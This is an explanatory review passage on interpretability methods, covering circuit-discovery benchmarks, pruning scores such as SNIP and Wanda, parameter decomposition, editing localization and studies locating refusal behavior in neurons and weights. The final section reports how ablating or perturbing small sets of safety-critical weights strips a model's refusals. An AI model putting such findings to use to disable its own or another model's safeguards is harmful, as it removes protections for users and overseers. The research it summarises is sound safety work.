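The table shows CMD for the three combinations of model and task on which Mueller and colleagues ran every method. The last column gives scores on a separate model with a known circuit, and in that column higher is better.

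| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
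| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution methods and mask optimization, the family that includes Edge Pruning, are the best ways to locate circuits. EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all models and both measures. Circuits built from whole components did poorly, partly because the benchmark measures size by counting all of a component's outgoing edges whenever the component is included.

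Exact patching was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 but did badly in Qwen. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may have worsened its results. They also suggest interactions between edges as a cause, but gradient scores don't account for those interactions either, so this can't fully explain why gradient scores did better.

The ablation method also affects the result. When EAP replaced activations with their averages instead of with activations from the matched prompt, its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.28. The benchmark always tests circuits with matched prompts, so scores computed the same way have an advantage. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had warned in 2024 that measures of a circuit's quality were not robust to such choices.

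For the known circuit, Mueller and colleagues followed an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, and trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified. They checked how well each method's scores separated the circuit's edges from the rest. EAP-IG with blended inputs, the best method overall on the other tests, did slightly worse here than plain EAP. EAP with average activations, whose circuits had preserved behavior poorly, had an AUC of 0.78, second only to EAP-IG with blended activations. So a circuit that preserves behavior well doesn't necessarily contain the right edges.

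Exact patching's AUC of 0.28 is worse than guessing. Too few examples would tend to push it toward 0.5 rather than below, so something else probably contributed. The test also covers only one model, and a circuit that researchers trained into a model may be easier or harder to find than one that formed on its own.

### The 2025 shared task and later entries

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

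Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning that started from EAP-IG scores. On the three combinations they tested, the average CPR rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG alone to 1.83, but the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging therefore helped find edges that improve performance but did not make the circuits more like the model.

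Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they selected edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with nonzero average scores had positive scores on some of ten samples of the data and negative scores on others. Discarding unstable edges and choosing the rest by optimization, instead of one at a time, brought mostly small gains. The optimizer was much better at maximizing the total score of the selected edges, but this barely improved faithfulness. They suspect that the scores are the weak point. Interactions between edges could also explain why faithfulness barely improved.

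The third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored complete paths from input to output in *IPE*. They recovered 97.5% of the components in the manual circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, but only 47.6% of its edges. Their CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen, which is not much better than random. They think their search examined too few of the paths in Qwen, the deeper model.

Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. A method's two scores can also come from different circuits, because the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. By the formulas above, CMD must be at least CPR minus 1 for any one set of circuits. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, so these two scores must come from different sets of circuits.

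CPR and CMD have diverged further in later entries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), whose method learns its scores by training, reported first place on the leaderboard in September 2026. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared that method's circuits with those of their own JuntaLearner on twelve model-task combinations. They attribute most of the Matryoshka method's higher CPR to circuits that overshoot the full model. Its CMD averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. The Matryoshka circuits reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes, so they may still be better for someone who wants a small circuit that performs the task well.

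### Stability across data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with another sample. They first patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so the effects vary even without approximation. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

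Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to distinguish an edge with an average effect of 1 from one with 0.5, but not from one with 0.95. Whether an edge close to the cutoff is included in the circuit can therefore depend on which prompts are sampled.

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets for each task, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8, which corresponds to about 89% shared edges.

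Newly generated datasets gave a higher average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. This is surprising because a new sample should vary at least as much as a resampled one. The averages are not strictly comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement.

The choice of settings sometimes affected the circuits more than the data did. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant's circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the median circuit. But these circuits had just 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model's answer on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap mainly shows that unsuccessful circuits differ. The Greater-Than result is more worrying because most of the circuits there matched the full model about 80% of the time, yet one had an index of 0.086 with the median circuit.

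Better scoring can reduce some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced the EAP-IG formula with conductance along the same path. They prove that when a metric is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives a higher score to the branch whose patch has the larger effect, while EAP-IG may not. Suppose we add a second branch to the earlier example with $y = x^2$, so that $M = y^2 + 0.8x$. The first branch still has an effect of 1, a conductance of 1 and an EAP-IG score of 2/3. The second has an effect of 0.8 and gets 0.8 from both methods, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks it above the first. In four models and three tasks, conductance circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and the two kinds were about equally faithful.

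No scoring formula can help if the model works differently on different prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across sentence templates. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. An average over both groups would mix two mechanisms. They conclude that one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.

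Faithfulness can also vary enormously between prompts, as Miller and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues found prompts where a circuit's faithfulness differed from 1 by as much as 20. They attribute this to the denominator, which is the difference in the full model's metric between the clean and corrupted prompts. If that difference is only 0.01, a circuit that is off by 0.2 has an error of 20. If the difference is 0.8, the same discrepancy gives an error of 0.25. Extreme values on single prompts are therefore a poor reason to reject a circuit.

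### Consistency within a task and specificity to it

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani found that, across six tasks and five models, circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific to their tasks, while neuron circuits were the reverse. With RelP, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 26.8 points with RelP and 29.4 with EAP-IG. The contrast between the two kinds of circuit was a little weaker with RelP than with EAP-IG.

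For most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same mix of components. The circuit components were thus important, but for almost every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker.

Excluding the components that circuits share didn't isolate what was specific to a task either. Ablating only the components in one task's circuit and not in another's usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

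Circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neuron circuits. Intervening on a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than intervening on other tasks' circuits, and the difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent across prompts than neuron circuits. Li and Subramani consider these results preliminary.

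Inconsistent circuits can also reflect inconsistent abilities. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems by the number of digits in each operand and scored Gemma-2-2B's edges separately for each of the 64 combinations. The edge rankings differed most clearly between problems with a longer first number and those with a longer second number. Swapping the lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition should show neither difference. Using a single circuit for all these problems would have hidden this weakness.

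### When estimates and measurements agree

Gradient estimates of a single patch's effect have been most accurate when the patch is small and the rest of the model responds to it almost linearly, as with most attention heads in GPT-2 small. But accuracy can vary greatly between models, even for the same kind of component.

Gradient scores rank components more reliably than they estimate effect sizes, provided that a few components have much larger effects than the rest. Averaging over more prompts helps to separate components with similar effects, but it can't identify a component whose effect the gradient misses on every prompt.

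Gradient scores have worked well for finding circuits when the prompts shared a template and researchers used the same replacement values for scoring and testing. They are less likely to work when the prompts vary, the components interact strongly or the circuit is very small.

None of this would have clearly predicted the difference between GR00T and π0.5. The safest check is to run exact patching on a sample of components in the model under study, including some with low gradient scores.

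## Scores for individual weights and parameter components

The Taylor expansion behind attribution patching can also score weights, which, unlike activations, stay the same from one input to the next. Researchers first used such scores to shrink networks by removing weights that hardly affected the loss. They now also use the scores to look for the weights behind a particular behavior and to decide where to edit a model.

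### SNIP, Optimal Brain Damage and Wanda

Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so the first-order estimate of the change in the loss $L$ is $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, use the size of this estimate as the weight's score:

$$\text{SNIP} = \left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

One way to score a weight is to multiply it by a switch $c$, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is not, and take the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$. This derivative equals $w\,\partial L/\partial w$, and one backward pass computes it for every weight, as in attribution patching. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the same score to find circuits in image networks.

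Lee and colleagues designed SNIP for pruning a network before training. In a trained network the average gradient of the training loss is near zero, which is why Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), used the second-order term instead:

$$\text{saliency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\,w^2$$

*Optimal Brain Damage* uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, which takes about as much work to compute as the gradient but ignores interactions between weights. The full Hessian of its digit-recognition network, which had about 2,600 weights, would have had 6.5 million entries. The predicted rise in the loss matched the actual rise for about the first 800 deleted weights, then diverged from it, partly because the interactions had become more important. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions and reported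 that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

Wanda, a method for large language models, uses no derivatives at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer as

$$\text{Wanda} = |W_{ij}|\,\|x_j\|$$

where $\|x_j\|$ is the square root of the sum of $x_j^2$ over all tokens in a sample of text. They then remove the lowest-scoring weights into each output. When they removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Removing the smallest weights instead lowered it to 46.9%. LLaMA-2-70B lost almost nothing under Wanda.

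Wanda's score exactly measures how much removing a single weight changes the layer's own output. Zeroing $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, so the squared change summed over tokens is the square of the score. Sun and colleagues therefore describe Wanda as something like Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with that neuron's output as the target instead of the training loss. The score doesn't account for what later layers do with the output.

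SNIP accounts for the later layers through the gradient. On a single token, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $x_j$ times the gradient at output $i$, which is the same for all weights into that output. SNIP and Wanda therefore rank those weights identically on one token, unless the shared gradient is zero. Over several tokens, the rankings can differ because tokens with large gradients count more in SNIP's score and contributions with opposite signs cancel.

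For example, suppose a neuron computes $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights are 1. On the first prompt the inputs are (1, 0) and the loss is $5(h-1)^2$. On the second they are (0, 3) and the loss is $0.1(h-3)^2$. Both losses are zero, so the network is at a minimum.

| Score | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 5 | 0.9 |
| Wanda | 1 | 3 |
| Actual rise in total loss when zeroed | 5 | 0.9 |

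SNIP gives a tie. Optimal Brain Damage ranks $w_1$ first and is exactly right here because the loss is quadratic and the weights do not interact. Wanda ranks $w_2$ first because removing it changes the neuron's output more, although the loss barely depends on that change.

The tie disappears if we replace the training loss with a metric whose gradient is not zero. If the metric is the neuron's output on the first prompt, SNIP gives $w_1$ a score of 1 and $w_2$ a score of 0, and both scores are exact. Researchers can still use SNIP on a trained model if they choose data or a metric specific to one behavior, as some have done for safety behavior.

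### Splitting weights into parameter components

A single weight is rarely a meaningful unit, since even a simple computation can involve many weights in several layers. Parameter decomposition is meant to find larger units. It treats all of a model's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and splits it into a sum of parameter components, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$, only a few of which should matter on any given input.

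*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. The neurons involved might be spread over several layers, but a single direction in weight space should encode the fact. Removing that direction should change the output when the model uses the fact and not otherwise.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, learns the components by repeating these steps:

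1. Compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to all its weights, and use it to estimate each component's effect. For a single output $f$, the estimate is the dot product $\nabla_\theta f \cdot P_c$.
2. Add up the $k$ components with the largest attributions, and run the model with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this run reproduces the original output, while also keeping each component simple and their sum close to $\theta$.

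If a component contained one weight, its estimated effect would be the SNIP score without the absolute value. Measuring the effects exactly would require a forward pass for every combination of ablated components.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors, including one model that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. But the method often needed extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues suspected the gradients as one cause, because gradients become unreliable where a softmax is saturated. Errors in the attributions are also more harmful here than in an ordinary ranking, because the attributions determine which components take part in the second run, and a mistake can affect what the components become.

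Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dropped the gradient attributions in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They give three reasons for replacing the earlier method. Each of its components needs as much memory as the whole model. Its results depend heavily on $k$, and nobody would know the right value in advance for a realistic model. Gradient attributions are also often poor approximations of a component's true causal importance.

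The replacement splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads a single direction of the layer's input and writes a single direction of its output. For each input, a small network predicts every subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ therefore stays intact, while one with $g = 0$ can be scaled down by any amount. A second penalty pushes every $g$ toward zero, so $g$ should stay high only where ablating the subcomponent would change the output.

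A component's causal importance is therefore a learned prediction of how necessary the component is, trained on actual ablations. Gradients still train the predictor, but they no longer serve as the score. This version recovered the mechanisms of all the earlier toy models and two harder ones that had been very difficult for the attribution-based method.

### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, moved from toy models to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all its weight matrices except the embedding and unembedding into subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 of these were causally important at each token position.

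An ordinary faithfulness test checks only whether the important subcomponents reproduce the output on their own. A stricter rule requires every set of subcomponents that includes the important ones to reproduce it. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to a logit. Removing both changes nothing, so the ordinary test would let us call both unimportant. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5, so the stricter rule counts both as important.

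The rule also excludes decompositions that memorize the data. Without it, researchers could invent a separate component for each input, construct it to give the right output, and mark it as important only for that input. Each component would pass the ordinary test without revealing anything about how the model works. Such a decomposition would fail the stricter rule because adding components invented for other inputs would make the output wrong.

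Nobody can test every set of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues combine random ablations with adversarial ones, in which an optimizer searches for the most damaging combination. The results meet the requirement only in part. The loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 under random ablation, a level the original had reached after 27% of its training compute. Keeping only the important subcomponents gave a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which corresponds to 8% to 12% of the compute. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 after 320 steps.

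Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not necessarily complete robustness. A strong enough adversary can combine tiny effects from many unused parts of the model and so rule out a decomposition that is accurate for practical purposes. They are not sure how much robustness is enough.

Circuits found without adversarial ablation can fail under it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without adversarial ablation for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her" found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Adversarially ablating the other subcomponents lowered it to below 0.0005, because the six could not suppress pathways that lead to other words. A search with adversarial ablation found a set of 150, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack.

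Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits are incomplete in the same way. The six subcomponents are still sufficient in the ordinary sense, and they even worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But the adversarial result shows that other parts matter too.

The decomposition also found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spread over several attention heads, that produce much of the model's attention to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens. In comments on a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader worried that the method depends on components being rarely used, while the circuits most relevant to safety might be active almost all the time. One of the researchers replied that the method can find such components but would struggle to separate several in the same layer if all were used on every token.

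The researchers use gradients again when they connect subcomponents into a graph. They score each edge by gradient times activation along the direct route, as in the attribution graphs for transcoder features, but also multiply by the earlier subcomponent's causal importance. Saturated attention can make these scores too small, as it does in attribution patching. The method's account of which subcomponents matter is therefore better tested than its account of how they interact.

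### Choosing where to edit

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model using a subcomponent that was active on the first characters of emoticons. They changed its output direction to favor the letter "o", so that the model predicted surprised faces. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case. LoRA, a standard way of training a small addition to a weight matrix, achieved a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects when trained on 947 examples.

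A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited part was the right one. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that such an edit does not show that editing works better where localization scores are higher, that the behavior can be changed only there, or that no other place would work better. They tested causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and then restores clean activations. The tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit when changing a fact.

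A layer can be a possible place to edit a fact even if zeroing its contribution has no effect. Suppose $M = a + b$, where one layer contributes $a = 5$ from a stored fact and another contributes $b = 0$. Zeroing the first lowers $M$ by 5 and zeroing the second does nothing, so only the first appears to hold the fact. But lowering either contribution by 6 changes $M$ to −1. The gradient of $M$ is 1 with respect to both contributions, which correctly indicates that either layer could be edited. In a real model, the better choice also depends on side effects and on whether the change applies to rephrased questions.

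Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up on more models, which again found that the choice of layer predicted success better than tracing scores did. The paper itself proposes using gradients for both the old fact and the new one to choose the layer. Tracing results can also change with the wording of a fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location gave layers 12, 16 and 20, although results tended to fall in the same region of the model.

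Tracing can still be a reasonable starting point. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a block of adjacent layers. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time at traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers. On a finer test of whether the edits generalized, traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three scored 70.9. Choosing layers separately for each input scored slightly higher than tracing on both measures, at 96.0% and 76.3.

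*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that how well tracing scores predict editing success depends on the model. It studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing Dream kept working well in later layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Gradient attribution and ablation closely agreed with tracing in both models, so inaccurate scores probably don't explain the gap. The researchers chose where to edit by trying edits at different layers and token positions and measuring the results.

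## Locating safety behavior in neurons and weights

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually in a late stage of training called safety alignment. Further training on as few as a hundred ordinary examples can undo much of this alignment. Researchers have therefore looked for the neurons and weights responsible for refusals, to explain this fragility and to protect those parts of the model.

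Refusals are harder to trace than a choice between two names, because a refusal is a whole response that can be worded in many ways and that depends on general abilities. To decline a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognize that it is harmful, and write a sensible answer. Damage to any of these abilities can change how often the model refuses.

### Gradients, activation contrasts and probes

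Researchers use three kinds of score to choose candidate neurons and weights. Gradient scores use the same estimates as attribution patching and SNIP, with a safety metric such as the probability of a refusal. Activation contrasts measure how much a neuron's activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts, or between an aligned and an unaligned model. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the neurons they rely on most become the candidates.

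Of the three, only gradient scores account for how the rest of the model uses a component. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. Its contrast is large and a probe could classify every prompt from it, yet its gradient is zero and ablating it changes nothing. Another neuron might have an activation of 1 on every prompt and add 1 to the refusal logit. It has no contrast and is useless to a probe, but setting it to zero makes refusals less likely.

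In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on each attention head of Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model from 2023. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But when the loss of general ability was the same, ablating the heads with the most accurate probes reduced refusals less than ablating weights chosen with a gradient score.

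### From the 2024 studies to newer scores

For their gradient score, Wei and colleagues used SNIP, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. They computed it once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with answers. Many of the weights with the highest safety scores also mattered for general ability, and removing them lowered average accuracy on six general tasks from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded weights that also scored highly for general ability. The remaining safety weights made up less than 3% of the model's weights, and removing them eliminated nearly all refusals while accuracy stayed above 50%.

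Wei and colleagues suggested that safety alignment is brittle because it depends on so few weights. They tested two models from one family and counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. They also call single weights "neurons", so their percentages are not comparable with those from studies that ablate whole neurons.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used an activation contrast between two models instead. They took a model trained on conversations and gave a copy of it further safety training that could only rescale the neurons' activations. Each neuron kept its original weights, so its activations in the two models were comparable. Its score is the root mean square of the difference over the $T$ tokens of the responses:

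$$\text{change}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{aligned}}(t) - a_i^{\text{unaligned}}(t)\big)^2}$$

One test of the top neurons copies their activations from the aligned model into the unaligned model at every token as the unaligned model writes a response. In three models with about 7 billion parameters, doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the aligned model's safety performance. Copying activations for the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

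The 90% figure depends on the benchmark and on how we calculate it. Chen and colleagues report safety scores for both models, with and without the patch, on four sets of harmful prompts. By these scores, the patch closed between 67% and 104% of the gap between the two models. That is still a strong effect for so few neurons, and it carried over to prompts the researchers had not used to find the neurons.

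When Chen and colleagues repeated the contrast with training for helpfulness, many of the same neurons had high scores. Copying the shared neurons' activations from a helpful model into a safe one made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the opposite. The two kinds of training seem to require different activations from the same neurons, which may explain why making a model safer often makes it less helpful. The overlap also suggests that subtracting everything that matters for general ability could discard neurons that safety depends on.

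Both studies used models that are now old, and later researchers have changed the scores. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replaced both factors in SNIP:

$$\text{ESI}_i = \left|\,\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here $S$ is the average safety rating that a second model gives the first model's responses. A response consists of discrete tokens, which have no gradient, so the method replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens during the backward pass. The factor $\sigma_i$ is a standard deviation representing how far weight $\theta_i$ is likely to move in training. Like SNIP's score, the result is a first-order estimate, but it estimates the effect of a typical change in the weight rather than the effect of removing it.

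When Qi and colleagues added random noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 15% to 59%. Choosing the weights with any of four other scores raised the share to at most 38%, and choosing them at random barely changed it. In ordinary models, the highest-scoring weights were mostly in the middle layers, in MLPs and in the matrices that compute attention values. In mixture-of-experts models, they were mostly in late MLP layers.

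*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to learn which components to keep, much as Edge Pruning does for connections. It reports a safety circuit containing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing this circuit eliminated almost all refusals and preserved 92.1% of the model's general capabilities.

### Agreement across datasets

If a model has a definite safety region, a method should find the same region whichever harmful requests it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for four published methods in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* For each method, they located ten regions, each with a different dataset. They measured overlap as the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one, which extends the Jaccard index to ten sets. They repeated the calculation after removing the components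 that the same method selected for general ability.

The table shows the range of results across models. SNIP and Wanda count as one method because they come from the same 2024 study.

| Score | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without general-ability components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
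| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in LoRA additions | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

SafeNeuron here is a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, which scores a neuron by how much removing it changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request. (A separate 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, who are not the team that studied IOI, has the same name.)

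The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers. Its first stage showed that models begin to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in roughly the same layers for all ten datasets. Its second stage narrows this range by measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues could not reproduce this step, and it did not lead to a single set of layers on three datasets.

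These overlaps are less damning than they look, because the index counts only weights shared by all ten regions as overlap. Suppose each region has 100 weights, with 80 shared by all ten regions and 20 unique to that region. The overlap is 80 divided by 280, or 0.29, even though any two regions share 80% of their weights. The real regions may have a smaller common core than this, but we can't determine that from the index alone. Wanda's overlap is higher partly because its score includes the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset.

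In another respect, the test was lenient, because nine of the ten datasets were samples from the same source. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this for SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B by removing general-ability components and then adding the datasets one at a time. Adding the last dataset lowered the overlap by only 3.3% when it came from the shared source, but by 23.7% when it was the one from elsewhere. With datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more when the datasets were more similar in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

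The low overlaps after removing general-ability components are the most serious result, because the case for a small safety-only region depends on that removal. Li and colleagues suggest that such a region may not exist, that its boundary may be vague, or that other components may take over when part of it fails. They do not conclude that the methods fail, because two regions with little overlap could both control refusals.

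Other measures of stability are much higher, but they cover less varied conditions. Chen and colleagues found overlaps above 95% between neurons from five training runs, but the runs differed only in their random seeds.

### Small sets with transferable effects

The effects of a set of neurons can carry over to new prompts even if another dataset would have selected a different set. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text. To shortlist neurons, they used a probe that separated harmful requests the model had refused from safe ones it had answered. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests, and kept the neurons for which this lowered the probability of a refusal significantly more than it did for control neurons.

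They found 48 to 130 neurons per model, or about 0.01% of the total. Ablating them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same sources and by 2 to 21 points on a separate benchmark. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by less than 2.5% in eight of the ten models and by at most 7.4%. Larger models did not have more of these neurons.

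The search for neurons that respond to harmful images, by contrast, found at most nine per model and none in two models. Ablating them lowered refusals by up to 40 points on new images from the same collection, but by no more than 6.3 points on other images. These neurons probably respond to features of that collection, which a test on data from the same source would not have revealed. The effect of the text neurons did carry over to the separate benchmark, although it was smaller there in every model.

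In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into an unaligned model of the same architecture, rather than ablating them. They did this for two pairs of models and tested the hybrids on requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered.

Copying all the MLP weights transferred far more refusals than copying all the attention weights. In the larger test, which covered one pair of models, the hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 61 of 100 harmful requests, while the hybrid with copied attention weights refused 8. Size may explain part of this difference, since MLPs contain most of the weights in these models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the other pair, the MLPs have about four times as many weights as the attention layers.

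Within the MLPs, Zong and colleagues copied blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that increased refusals most. The block with layers 8 to 11, counting from zero, was added first in all six searches. This consistency across two architectures is impressive, but the margins were small. In the larger test, this block alone transferred 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block transferred 11. In one of the six searches, no single block transferred any refusals, so the order depended on a tie-break that counted other safe answers.

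The effects of the blocks were not additive either. In the larger test, six blocks transferred 64 refusals and all seven transferred 61. Copying whole layers in that pair, including attention, transferred 44 refusals from the second half of the network and only 24 from the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. The transplants are therefore good evidence that MLPs matter more than attention, but weaker evidence that a few middle layers have a special role.

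### Refusal decisions, wording and knowledge of harm

A component that affects refusals could help the model recognize harm, decide whether to refuse, or choose the words of the refusal. A test that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" can't distinguish these roles. If an ablated model warns that the user's plan is illegal instead of saying "I can't help with that", the test counts this as a safety failure.

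Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, separate these possibilities more clearly. Their metric is the average logit of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that typically begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They run the model on a harmful prompt and on a slightly altered version, then multiply the change in each neuron's activation by how strongly its output weights raise or lower the metric. This resembles attribution patching but counts only a neuron's direct effect on the logits.

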